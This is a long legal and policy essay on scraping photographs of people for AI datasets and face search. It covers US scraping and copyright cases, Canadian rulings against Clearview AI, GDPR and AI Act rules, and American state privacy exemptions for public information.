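People can sincerely object to scraping and still use chatbots, since giving up chatbots would not take anyone's pictures out of a dataset. Someone can likewise want stricter rules for factory farms and still buy supermarket eggs. Defenders of scraping can argue that the objections are shallow and that what people do is a better guide than what they tell a pollster. That is probably true of some people, since disapproving in a survey takes no effort.

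Behaviour is also a poor guide when people do not know what they are choosing. According to Taylor Wessing, the Cologne court noted that users usually miss general references in privacy policies. The choices of people who know about a use and can easily refuse it would be better evidence, but so far collectors have seldom offered both clear notice and an easy way to refuse.

Even clear evidence about what users do would reveal little about the other people in their pictures. *Everyone's Privacy Matters!* (Niu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) analyses pictures of faces that Twitter users had posted, and treats the privacy of bystanders as a separate problem. For example, a wedding guest in a picture that someone else posted has not posted anything, so there is no behaviour to interpret.

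*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes asking a group for consent instead of asking each person. It imagines an assembly of social media users and non-users that hears evidence and then decides whether a company may train image generators on old uploads. In this example, the assembly refuses because people could not have known about such generators when they posted. The company could ask again later about newer pictures, and the assembly might then allow some types but not others.

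Including non-users in an assembly would give a say to people like the wedding guest, whom settings and opt-out forms don't reach. It would also take far less work than contacting everyone in a billion pictures. But a group's approval is not the informed consent of each person pictured, and someone who would have refused would still end up in the dataset. An assembly could supplement a right to refuse but would be a poor replacement for it.

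## What website owners and photographers can object to

Website owners and photographers can sue a scraper on grounds that a guest in a wedding photo lacks, such as the site's terms of use, control of its server, or copyright. They can also drop those claims or sell permission to copy, and the guest benefits only if one of them sues, wins and gets the copies deleted.

| Claim | Who can sue | What they must show |
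|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a computer (US) | The website owner | The scraper got past a barrier such as a password and caused technical harm |
| Breach of terms of use | The website owner | The scraper had agreed to the terms and broke them |
| Bypassing a technical barrier (US) | Copyright owners and some others whom the bypassing injures | The barrier protects copyrighted work with the owner's authority |
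| Copyright infringement | The photographer or another owner | The scraper copied the work without permission and no exception applies |

### Whether copying a public page is hacking

hiQ Labs used programs to copy names, job titles and work histories from public profiles on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. It sold employers predictions about which employees were likely to leave. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and said it had begun blocking its programs, and hiQ sued for the right to continue. The dispute was about text, but profile photographs are often on the same public pages.

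LinkedIn relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, Judge Marsha Berzon (2022) wrote for the federal appeals court that copying from a public page is probably not unauthorised access. The court did not settle what the Act means, because it only had to decide whether hiQ could keep its access while the case went on.

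Congress had compared the offence to breaking and entering, and getting around a password fits that comparison. A public page has no password to get around, so Berzon did not think the Act covered a visitor who kept using one after receiving a letter telling them to stay away. Facebook had won a similar claim against Power Ventures, but that company had gone into password-protected profiles.

Someone who sues under the Act must also show technical harm, such as corrupted files, and LinkedIn had not alleged any. A stranger having a copy of someone's photo does not count as technical harm.

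LinkedIn cited its members' privacy mainly because losing their goodwill would hurt its business. The trial judge had accepted that a member who makes a profile public does not necessarily want others to use it however they like, but Berzon gave little weight to this. She doubted that such members expected privacy, and pointed out that LinkedIn itself sold recruiters a tool that alerted them when members changed their profiles. She thought hiQ's survival as a business mattered more, and worried that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may copy public data could create "information monopolies".

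hiQ lost the case in the end. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who logged in to the site, according to the law firm Proskauer (2022). The next month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, recorded in hiQ and LinkedIn's *Stip. & Prop. Consent Judgment & Permanent Injunction* (2022). It also had to destroy the profile data and the software it had made from them (National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment* describes the terms).

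LinkedIn's members benefited from the deletion, although LinkedIn received the money and could have settled for money alone. The agreement also sets no precedent, as the law firm ZwillGen explains in *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022), so other websites cannot rely on it.

### Terms of use and visitors who never log in

hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's terms when it had an account. Bright Data, a large Israeli scraping company, avoided this problem when Meta sued it for copying public pages from Facebook and Instagram. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy, in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*, explains the ruling of January 2024, which came from Edward Chen, the same trial judge as in the hiQ case.

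Bright Data had accounts with Meta but closed them after Meta told it to stop scraping. Judge Chen found no evidence that it had ever scraped while logged in, and held that Meta's terms applied only to "users", meaning people with accounts. Facebook's 2009 terms had also covered visitors without accounts, but Meta had since removed that clause. Meta also argued that its ban on scraping continued after an account closed, but Chen refused to enforce a ban with no end date.

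Logged-out copying therefore avoids the website owner's two most obvious claims, because the scraper has not bypassed an access barrier or accepted an agreement. McCarthy notes that courts had previously tended to hold scrapers to any terms they knew about, even if they had not logged in. The ruling may depend on how Meta worded its terms, so he asks whether Meta could rewrite them and try again.

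Rewriting the terms might not help if enforcing them would conflict with federal copyright law. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed the social network X's complaint against Bright Data. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he held that enforcing X's contract against scraping would create such a conflict. People who post on X keep the copyright in their posts. If X could forbid everyone else to copy them, it would have "de facto copyright ownership" of other people's work, in Alsup's words, quoted by Courthouse News.

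Alsup also doubted that X was trying to protect its users' privacy, because X allowed copying "so long as it gets paid". X sells its own tools for extracting public data, according to the court's *Order Dismissing Complaint*. Even if X had won, paying customers might still have been able to copy its users' photographs of people.

Websites can still require visitors to log in before they see any pictures. A login restricts access and usually comes with an agreement, and it would probably protect a wedding guest better than a lawsuit after the pictures are copied. But Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks whether the world would be better if Meta hid everything behind a password. People without accounts would lose access to pictures that their owners want the public to see.

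### Getting past a barrier against programs

Some websites are open to people but try to block programs. Google's SearchGuard system, for example, uses puzzles and hidden checks to keep programs away from its search results. Such protection could matter a great deal to people in photographs, because collectors have built large face datasets by downloading pictures through search engines.

SerpApi runs Google searches that look like an ordinary person's and sells the results. Reddit (2025), the discussion site, alleged in a complaint that SerpApi and two other companies had got past Google's controls and, in two weeks, opened almost three billion result pages containing Reddit material, including images. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, complaining in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* that the company resells content, such as images, that Google licenses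 from others.

Both companies sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. A website can use this law against someone who never logged in, but the law protects copyright, and other people own the copyright to most of what appears in search results.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers has ruled against Google twice in its scraping suit against SerpApi. On 20 July 2026 she permanently dismissed its claim over ordinary search results, and on 9 November she dismissed the rest, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that the July ruling found Google had not plausibly shown it ran SearchGuard with the copyright owners' authority. In November the judge gave Google 21 days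 to amend its complaint (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

Reddit did better in New York, where a federal court let most of its claims under the Act go ahead. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Reddit had described the terms of its deal with Google, including requirements to protect its content from unauthorised access. The court also rejected the argument that SearchGuard controls nothing because people can read the same pages, comparing the system to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays closed to other visitors.

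The New York ruling gave users' interests more weight than the LinkedIn ruling did. Reddit lets people delete their posts, and the court accepted that scrapers who get around this could damage Reddit's reputation. It thought that being able to delete posts helped people talk openly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. Someone who deletes a photograph has the same reason to want every copy removed as someone who deletes a post.

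However, the injury the court recognised was Reddit's, and it ruled only that the case could continue. The Act lets "any person injured" sue, but the court limited this to injuries the Act was meant to prevent, which concern copyrighted work. A guest who complains only of lost privacy probably could not sue.

SerpApi says Reddit wants to charge for its users' posts rather than protect them, according to Ars Technica's *Google Won't Give Up Odd War Against AI Web Scraping*. Reddit does license its content to Google and OpenAI, which makes the accusation more plausible. But Reddit could want both payment and control over deleted posts.

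Meredith Rose, a lawyer at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, told Ars Technica that attempts to block scrapers also harm research, archiving and journalism. They could also hinder auditors such as Hong and colleagues, who had to download pictures automatically to find the résumés and children's photographs in CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion image addresses.

### What photographers can claim

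Photographers have a more direct claim than websites because they own the copyright in their pictures. They have to show that someone copied a picture without permission, but not that a scraper got past an access barrier or accepted any terms. The dispute is then usually about whether a copyright exception applies.

The main US exception to copyright is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the work's market. *How Do Data Owners Say No* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites cases against Anthropic and Meta in which judges held that training AI on copyrighted material was fair use, while the collection of material from pirate sources remained in dispute. None of the four factors covers whether a person in a photograph objects or whether the picture reveals something private.

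EU law has more specific exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. Research organisations can copy for scientific purposes even if the owner objects. Anyone else can copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, and for online works the reservation must be machine-readable.

The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested these exceptions in a lawsuit against LAION, the nonprofit behind LAION-5B. LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo agency's website to compare the image with its text description. The agency's terms banned automated programs, and Kneschke argued that the ban was a valid refusal, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

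Robert Kneschke lost his case against LAION in Hamburg's regional court in September 2024 and again on appeal on 10 December 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the appeal court counted LAION as a non-commercial research body, so LAION could use the exception that owners cannot opt out of. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court held that the general exception also applied because the agency's ban was not machine-readable. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

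Machine-readability could matter more than the research exception, since most companies cannot claim to be research bodies. The agency had written its ban in ordinary language. Today's language models can easily read such a ban, so a court might decide differently about a picture copied now. Photographers would be safer if they also used a standard machine-readable signal.

Even a win for Kneschke would do little for the people in photographs. Only the copyright owner can reserve the right, so a wedding guest would have to persuade the photographer to do it. A photographer who wins may also license the pictures for AI training, which would leave the guest's face in the dataset. The guest keeps data protection rights even when a copyright exception applies, because the EU's copyright directive requires anyone processing personal data under it to follow data protection law.

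A Creative Commons licence can remove the photographer's objection. Under the most permissive common licence, the picture's owner can object to little more than a missing credit. A licence that rules out commercial use, like those on most MegaFace pictures, may leave the owner a claim against companies that used the dataset. Both kinds of licence cover only the photographer's rights and do not replace the consent of the person pictured.

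### Signals that programs are meant to read

Website owners and photographers can also object without going to court by attaching a refusal to the site or the picture. A site's robots.txt file lists programs by name, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and the parts of the site that each may visit. Tags in a page's code can ask AI developers not to use its contents, and terms of use can forbid scraping. Photographers can put a copyright notice in the caption, in the picture or in the file's metadata. They can also place a watermark, a visible name or logo, across the image.

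Programs can ignore all of these. Berzon describes following robots.txt as voluntary, and CommonPool's download program ignores the file by default. Lee and colleagues report that German law makes robots.txt enforceable, with exceptions for scientific research.

Lee and colleagues measured how many of these signals the pictures in CommonPool carry. They used two official samples, of 12.8 million and 128 million entries, and kept the entries that had English captions and pictures they could still download. The table's figures come from the smaller sample, except those for watermarks, which come from a separate random set.

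| Signal | Pictures examined | Share with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice in the caption, picture or file data | 4.8 million | 2.6% |
| Watermark | 955 | 11.1% |
| Host's terms forbid scraping | 2.1 million from the 50 most common web domains | 60% |
| Host's robots.txt bans GPTBot completely | 1.1 million from those domains, where a robots.txt file was found | 48% |

The larger sample gave almost the same share of copyright notices. From that share, Lee and colleagues estimated that about 122 million pictures with English captions in the whole of CommonPool carry one. This figure doesn't show how many owners refused permission, because a notice claims ownership without necessarily forbidding a use, and the team's search also counted Creative Commons notices, which give permission. Copyright also exists without a notice, so the lack of one doesn't make a picture free to use.

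A developer who wanted to respect the notices would have to look in several places. The team found about 89% of them in the files' hidden data and 9% in captions. Fewer than 750 of the 123,096 pictures with a notice had notices in more than one of the three places.

Watermarks are much more common but harder for software to find. A detector that was about 97% accurate on a standard test found only 52% of the watermarks in the CommonPool pictures, and more than half of the pictures it flagged had none. The software often mistook ordinary writing in a picture for a watermark. LAION-5B comes with a watermark score for each picture, meant to let users avoid watermarked images, but two-thirds of the pictures it flagged in the team's check had no watermark. Developers who tried to respect watermarks would therefore still miss many of them.

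The terms-of-use figure covers only the 50 most common web domains, which supply about 45% of the English-captioned pictures. Nearly all the bans forbid scraping in general and don't mention AI. The figure is also uncertain because CommonPool records the address of each image file but not of the page that showed it. About 46% of the pictures from these domains came from companies that store or deliver files for other websites. A photographer's own site might forbid copying, but an auditor who sees only the storage company's address cannot find that site's terms.

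Website owners mostly use robots.txt to refuse AI companies by name. Where the file mentioned GPTBot, it banned that program from the whole site for 93% of the pictures. Rules for all programs did so for only 4%, and rules for Google's image crawler never did. Anyone can therefore use a program with another name to download the CommonPool pictures, even from sites that have refused OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

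Many of these refusals came too late to affect how Gadre and colleagues built CommonPool. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, after they had finished downloading. Common Crawl, which supplied the addresses, follows robots.txt, yet 28% of the pictures in the robots.txt check came from hosts that now ban its crawler completely. Lee and colleagues suspect that these sites added the ban after Common Crawl had visited. The list of addresses has not changed, so each new user still gets addresses on sites that have since refused.

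Lee and colleagues recommend one standard signal for AI training, and a rule that developers may use a picture only if its owner has opted in. They also want datasets to include the address of the page where each picture appeared. That would help the guest find out who posted the picture, but would also help strangers identify the guest, since such pages often name people. For their study, they treat whoever put a picture on a web page as its owner. Under an opt-in rule with that definition, the friend who posted the wedding photograph could agree to its use without asking the guest.

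## Whether a picture that anyone can see may be collected without consent

When someone in a collected picture relies on privacy law, the collector will usually reply that the picture was already public. This defense works better in some places than in others. Canadian laws do not require consent for some public information but still limit what a company may do with it. European law has no general exception for public information, while many American states exclude such information from their privacy laws altogether.

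### The Canadian rules

The fullest court rulings on this question concern the face search company Clearview AI. In February 2021 the privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec jointly reported that the company had broken the privacy laws of all four jurisdictions. Clearview stopped serving Canadian customers but refused to stop collecting Canadians' pictures or to delete the ones it had. The three provincial commissioners then issued orders against it, and the company challenged all three orders in court.

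Under British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act, an organisation needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose information about them, unless the Act makes an exception. A reasonable person must also consider the organisation's purposes appropriate in the circumstances. Justice Iyer explains both conditions in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), a ruling of the province's Court of Appeal.

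One exception covers publicly available information, but only from sources that a regulation lists. These include telephone and professional directories, provided that people can refuse to appear in them, and official registries open to the public. The list also includes any "printed or electronic publication" open to the public, and the regulation gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples.

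The exception removes only the need for consent. A company relying on it must still have an appropriate purpose, as the law firm BLG explains in *Beyond BC* (2026). For example, the company might be allowed to copy a photograph from a newspaper but not to use the copy however it likes.

### Whether a social network is a publication

Clearview argued that "publication" in its ordinary sense covers everything on the internet that anyone can read. In its view, no clear line separates newspapers from social media, because newspapers post on social media and allow reader comments on their websites.

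The commissioners thought that courts should read exceptions to privacy rights narrowly because those rights have nearly constitutional status in Canada. They also distinguished social media pages from publications such as magazines, because a page keeps changing and its users have some control over what it shows. Someone who posts a wedding photo can delete it a week later or limit it to friends, but nobody can recall a printed magazine. If every public page counted as a publication, a company could make that control worthless by copying the page before its users changed it.

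On 18 February 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld this reading. It noted that the regulation's examples are all works whose authors create the content, whereas users create the content on social media. Anything the commissioner added to the list had to be of the same kind as the examples.

Clearview also claimed that the Act gives companies a right to use personal information, equal to a person's right to protect it. The court replied that the Act weighs a person's right against a company's need, not against another right. It took that idea from a case about Facebook, which the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in 2025 to hear on appeal.

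The argument about who creates the content hardly helps the wedding guest, who created neither the newspaper nor the friend's post. If a local paper printed the same photograph without asking the guest, British Columbia's exception would seem to cover it, since that part of the regulation doesn't require the person pictured to have supplied the information. Labeled Faces in the Wild took its faces from news pages. A collector who did that in British Columbia would have a much better argument about consent than Clearview had, and would have to defend its purpose instead.

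The ruling is also a little weaker than it looks, because the judges asked whether the commissioner's reasons supported his reading of the regulation, rather than deciding for themselves what it means. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal on 20 April 2026, according to the court's case record.

### Purposes that a reasonable person would accept

To judge whether a purpose is appropriate, the commissioners considered how sensitive the information was, whether the company had a genuine need for it, and whether collecting it would meet that need. They also considered whether a less intrusive method would work as well at a similar cost, and whether the loss of privacy was in proportion to the benefit.

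They found the information extremely sensitive. A face is central to someone's identity and changes little, Clearview had pictures of children, and it had collected billions of faces indiscriminately. They gave four reasons for rejecting the company's purpose:

- It had nothing to do with why people had posted the pictures.
- Clearview got the pictures from websites that did not know it was collecting them, and some of them complained.
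- Its use of the pictures could harm the people in them, for example through embarrassment or prosecution.
- It put a huge number of people at risk of misidentification or a data breach, though most of them would never have anything to do with a crime.

Clearview replied that it benefited the public by giving police a quick and accurate tool, and that a purpose can be legitimate even if it differs from that of the person who posted the picture. It added that the police had caused any harm that resulted from a search.

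Clearview's argument about purposes has some merit. Historians and reporters use old photographs for purposes the people in them never had in mind, and few would call that unreasonable. The third reason is also weak where it concerns prosecution, since a guilty person's interest in not getting caught deserves little protection. The fourth is much stronger. Clearview can find one suspect only by keeping face templates of millions of other people, and the police could not have justified collecting those people's faces one by one.

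The court was not persuaded by Clearview's attempt to claim the benefits of police work without the harms. The company sells to the police, but the judges agreed with the commissioner that its own purpose was commercial. They also rejected its complaint that the commissioner had in effect declared every commercial purpose unreasonable.

The answer could therefore be different for another collector. A laboratory that used scraped faces to test software for bias would not be selling the ability to search for any person, and its purpose would be easier to defend. But it would have to explain why a less intrusive method would not work, and Sony's FHIBE dataset shows that a company can collect faces for such tests with consent.

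### What the Alberta judge struck out

Alberta's law is similar, and the province's commissioner also decided that social media posts are not publications. Clearview challenged her order, arguing that the exception was so narrow that it breached the freedom of expression in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. British Columbia's judges had not ruled on that argument. They held that their own province's commissioner did not have to answer it, because he considered the regulation's wording clear.

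The Alberta judge ruled on it in 2025 and agreed with Clearview. According to a summary of the case, Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Justice Feasby accepted that the commissioner's reading of the regulation was reasonable. But that reading made the regulation a problem, because the exception then left out nearly everything on the internet, including what people post without any privacy settings. The regulation would restrict a search engine as much as Clearview, and he thought the province had not justified restricting harmless and harmful uses alike.

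A search engine could hardly operate if it had to ask for consent from everyone named or shown on a web page, so the judge could object to the rule without approving of Clearview.

As a remedy, the judge deleted the words "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper". Those examples had supported the narrow reading of "publication" in both Alberta and British Columbia. Without them, the term could include web pages that anyone can open. BLG (2025) thought the ruling could allow scraping and the training of AI models on the scraped material.

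The judge's change did less to open up pictures that people post of others. Alberta's exception applies only if it is reasonable to assume that the person pictured provided the information. Someone who posts a selfie on a public page has done so, but the wedding guest has not, so the change would not allow a collector to copy the friend's picture of the guest without consent. According to the law firm McInnes Cooper (2025), the federal exception similarly covers only publications to which the individual provided the information.

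Clearview still lost the Alberta case because of its purpose. Justice Feasby agreed with the commissioner that a reasonable person would not consider mass collection of face data for a commercial search service appropriate, and he left the order in place. On 4 December 2026 Alberta's Court of Appeal upheld his decision on the order. Mach (2026) reports in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* that the court confirmed the commissioner's finding that the company lacked a reasonable purpose. Clearview would lose on that ground even if every social media post counted as a publication.

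Quebec's commission ordered Clearview AI to destroy, within 90 days, the face templates it had made without people's consent, subject to an appeal to the Court of Quebec (*La Commission ordonne à Clearview AI de cesser ses pratiques*). The court had not yet ruled on the merits when Davidson and Ariganello wrote *Scraping The Surface* (April 2026). Mach reports that the court has since confirmed that Quebec's privacy law applies to Clearview's activity.

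Clearview has lost in all three provinces, but the rulings do not forbid scraping in general. A company with a more acceptable purpose could still argue about which web pages count as publications, and it would have more room to do so under Justice Feasby's wording than under British Columbia's.

### Finding a lawful ground in Europe

Under the GDPR, anyone who decides to collect a recognisable photograph needs one of the six grounds in Article 6, whether the picture comes from a studio or a public web page. The grounds are consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, protecting someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests.

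Someone photographing a volunteer can ask for consent on the spot, and the volunteer must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A company could also pay a model and rely on their contract instead of consent, but only for uses needed to carry out the contract.

Someone who scrapes pictures has no contact with the people in them and so cannot get their consent. They also have no contract with them. A public university might claim that its research is a public task if national law gives it that task. Companies mostly have to rely on legitimate interests, which the UK's ICO concluded in 2024 was the only legal ground available for training generative AI on scraped personal data.

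### The test for legitimate interests

A collector can rely on legitimate interests only if it has a legitimate interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Article 6 mentions children in particular as people whose interests may outweigh the collector's.

The first part, having a legitimate interest, is easy to pass. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. It accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it isn't against the law. When it considered whether the sale was necessary, it pointed out that the association could have asked its members first.

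A scraper can argue that it has no practical way to ask strangers for consent. But necessity also depends on whether the collector could manage with less data. The developer of a general image model could leave out pictures of faces, as CommonPool's makers could have done. Someone training a face recogniser needs faces, so the next question is whether their interests outweigh those of the people pictured.

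People's reasonable expectations matter a lot there. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, advised them in its Opinion 28/2024 to consider whether the data was public, where it came from, how the collector and the person are related, and whether people know that the data is online. A volunteer has read what the picture is for, whereas the guest may not know that the picture exists and has no relationship with the collector.

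Collectors can strengthen their legal case by intruding less on people's privacy. The Board suggests leaving out certain sources, obeying robots.txt files that refuse scraping, and letting people object before training starts. CommonPool's download program ignores robots.txt by default, so a European company that ran it without changing that setting would miss one of the easier ways to strengthen its case.

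### The stricter rule for measuring faces

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, unless one of its exceptions applies. This exception is required in addition to a lawful ground, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions.

A volunteer can give explicit consent, which is the first exception on the list. FHIBE's form asked for it by naming biometric information separately. A scraper cannot use consent and can no longer rely on its best ground under Article 6, and the research exception applies only under an EU or national law that provides safeguards. That usually leaves the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public".

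This wording is narrower than "publicly available" because it depends on who published the data. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that users manifestly make something public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand, through settings they understood, to show it to an unlimited number of people. The guest made no such choice, and the friend's choice of "everyone" does not count as the guest's, so a face search company cannot use this exception for the guest.

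A person who posts a selfie publicly has probably made public only the photograph, not the template Clearview makes from it, since the GDPR treats the two differently. In 2024 the Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the activist Max Schrems, holding that his public remark about his sexual orientation did not entitle Facebook to process other data on the subject. Publicly posted selfies are still a harder case, because Clearview could argue that a selfie contains everything its software measures, so the person made the measurements public too.

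A company that stores the guest's template so that customers can find the guest is plainly identifying people. The case is less clear for a developer who uses the guest's face to train a model and then deletes the face data, because the developer can argue that the purpose was never to identify the guest. That argument is stronger for a face detector than for WebFace260M, whose makers used software to decide which faces belonged to each of four million names.

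A photograph can be sensitive even if no one has measured the faces in it. A picture taken at a place of worship may suggest someone's religion, and one taken in a hospital may suggest an illness. In the 2023 Facebook case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, the ban applies even if only one item is sensitive. Anyone who scrapes billions of pictures will certainly collect some sensitive ones.

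### Telling people that their picture is in the collection

The GDPR also requires the collector to tell people who it is, why it wants their data, how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. The deadline for telling them depends on how the collector got the picture.

Article 13 covers data that comes directly from the person, and the collector must provide the information when it collects the data. Volunteers can read it before the first photograph, but people filmed without being asked have the same right to it. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Stockholm's transport company was collecting data directly from passengers when its ticket inspectors wore body cameras, so it had to inform them at the time. Signs can carry the most important points. In Europe, this ruling would have required at least notices like Duke's posters, and the hidden lens in Colorado would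 have been hard to defend.

Article 14 of the GDPR covers personal data that was not obtained from the person it concerns, which includes scraped pictures. The collector must normally inform the person within a month, and must say where the data came from and whether that source was public. So the guest should in principle get a message naming the photo site.

The guest will probably never get an individual notice. Under the GDPR, the collector need not inform people individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and under another article it need not identify someone merely to comply with the regulation. It must still protect people's interests in other ways, for example by publishing the information, but a dataset's makers can do that on a web page the guest has no reason to visit.

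The exception is easier to claim for a larger collection. Someone who copies 50 pictures from a local club's website can write to the club, but nobody can write to everyone pictured in CommonPool. The exception makes sense for a historian with thousands of old photographs. But a commercial collector chooses the size of its collection, and a regulator would have good reason to count that choice against it when balancing the interests.

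### When a platform trains on its own users' pictures

A platform can meet these requirements more easily than a scraper because it knows who its users are and can notify them and give them a form to object. The Cologne court relied partly on this in May 2025, when it let Meta train on public posts. That ruling was on an urgent application, so a court that hears full evidence could still decide differently.

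The court also thought that users who reveal sensitive details about themselves in public posts have manifestly made those details public. For other people who appear in those posts, it drew on case law on search engines and held that the ban on using their sensitive data takes effect only once they ask for its removal.

The comparison with search engines is not very convincing for photographs. People can type their own name into a search engine and see which pages come up, but they cannot search Meta's training data for their face. The guest would have to object to a use of a picture that they do not know about. The court's approach is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling that one sensitive item in an inseparable mass of data is enough.

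Objecting might not keep the guest's face out. Meta warned in its notice to users that it might still process information about people who had objected, or who had no account, if they appeared in an image that someone else had shared publicly. This is because an objection is attached to an account, not to a face. To honour an objection from everyone pictured, Meta would have to recognise their faces in other people's photographs, which would mean more biometric processing.

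In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. One change would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. Another would add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training dataset by accident, if the developer has tried to avoid collecting it and removes what it finds.

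The first change would mostly confirm what regulators already accept. Its unconditional right to object would improve on the present rule, which lets a company refuse if it has compelling reasons, but would help account holders far more than the people in their pictures. The second change could matter more for scraped photographs. It would answer the objection that any large collection contains sensitive data, though it would not help Clearview, which collects faces on purpose.

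### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security camera footage. The ban applies whether or not the person made the picture public, and requires no weighing of interests. It covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it.

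The wording closely describes Clearview's method but excludes most other collections of faces. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission says the ban does not apply to a database that nobody uses to recognise people, such as one used only to train or test a model. A collector can therefore copy millions of faces to train an image generator without breaking this rule.

The Act's ban is also limited to "untargeted" scraping. Police who look online for pictures of one suspect are targeting that person. VGGFace2 started with a list of 500,000 names, and a company that built a search database that way could try to argue that it had targeted everyone on the list. This would be a poor argument if the list were long enough, since anyone could then avoid the ban by first downloading a directory of names. But the Act does not say how many names would make scraping untargeted.

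The ban also refers to creating or expanding a database, so a company that stopped adding faces but kept selling searches of the existing ones might escape it. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or those developed solely for scientific research. The GDPR still applies to most of these collections, so the gaps in the ban do not make them lawful, but a regulator has to work through legal grounds, balancing tests and exceptions instead of relying on a single clear prohibition.

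### Public information in American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies. About twenty states have passed their own, and these typically exclude publicly available information from their definitions of personal data. The definitions vary by state, and so does their effect on someone whose picture anyone can see.

Virginia's definition of publicly available information covers government records and anything that a company reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the general public, either through widely distributed media or by the person. It also covers information obtained from someone the person disclosed it to, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. California has a similar rule. A company collecting pictures could argue that the wedding guest disclosed their face to the photographer and the friend and never told them to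 keep it private. The company needs only a reasonable basis for its belief, even if most people would find it odd to say that a guest discloses their face by attending a wedding.

Colorado's exception is stricter. Apart from government records, it covers only what the company reasonably believes the person has lawfully made public. The friend's post would not qualify unless the company could reasonably believe it was the guest's own.

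| Law | Public information it exempts | Must it come from the person pictured? |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Publications and a few listed sources | No, for publications |
| Alberta | Publications and a few listed sources | Yes, for publications |
| Canada, federal | Publications and a few listed sources | Yes, for publications |
| GDPR, for sensitive data | Anything "manifestly made public" | Yes |
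| Colorado | Anything lawfully made public, and government records | Yes, except government records |
| Virginia and California | The same, plus widely distributed media | No |

The exemption also removes more protections in these states than in Canada. In British Columbia, a company that copies a public newspaper photograph does not need consent but must still have an appropriate purpose. In Virginia, the photograph does not count as personal data, so the person pictured has no right under the privacy law to find out about the copy, have it deleted or object to its sale. Clearview lost in Canada mainly because of its purpose, and a regulator cannot consider purpose under a privacy law that exempts public information entirely.

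California's privacy law exempts publicly available information, but not biometric information that a business collects about someone without their knowledge. The law could therefore cover a biometric template made from a photograph even if it does not cover the photograph itself.

Virginia's law does nearly the reverse. Its definition of biometric data excludes both photographs and "data generated therefrom", which on a plain reading includes face templates. Connecticut's 2022 law covered such data when a company had generated it to identify a specific individual. Connecticut's version suits face search much better, because the danger comes from measuring the picture rather than from the picture alone.

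### Whether to narrow the American exemption

In *The Great Scrape* (2024), the American privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog make the main case for narrowing the exemption for public information. They argue that scraping conflicts with almost every principle in privacy law, including consent, openness, limits on new uses and collecting no more than necessary. Lawmakers let scrapers escape those principles by treating "public" as the opposite of "private", but people rely on hardly anyone looking at most of what is public about them.

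The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this idea in 1989. Reporters wanted the FBI's criminal record file on a man, and argued that each arrest or conviction was already on record somewhere. The Court held that he still had a privacy interest in the file, because a compiled file is very different from records scattered across separate courthouses. A face search engine similarly gathers scattered photographs of a person in seconds.

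Solove and Hartzog would allow scraping where it serves the public interest. This would protect researchers and reporters better than a ban, and collectors would have to show that their scraping qualifies. But someone has to decide what qualifies, and a regulator that can approve a university's audit and refuse a company's product can also refuse an audit that embarrasses the government.

The strongest objection to requiring consent is constitutional. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned the sale of pharmacy records, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech under the First Amendment. Courts may therefore strike down a rule that requires consent to use public facts, and a broad exemption for those facts protects the rest of the law from that challenge. Legal scholars such as Eugene Volokh have long warned that a right to control information about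 oneself is in practice a right to stop other people from talking.

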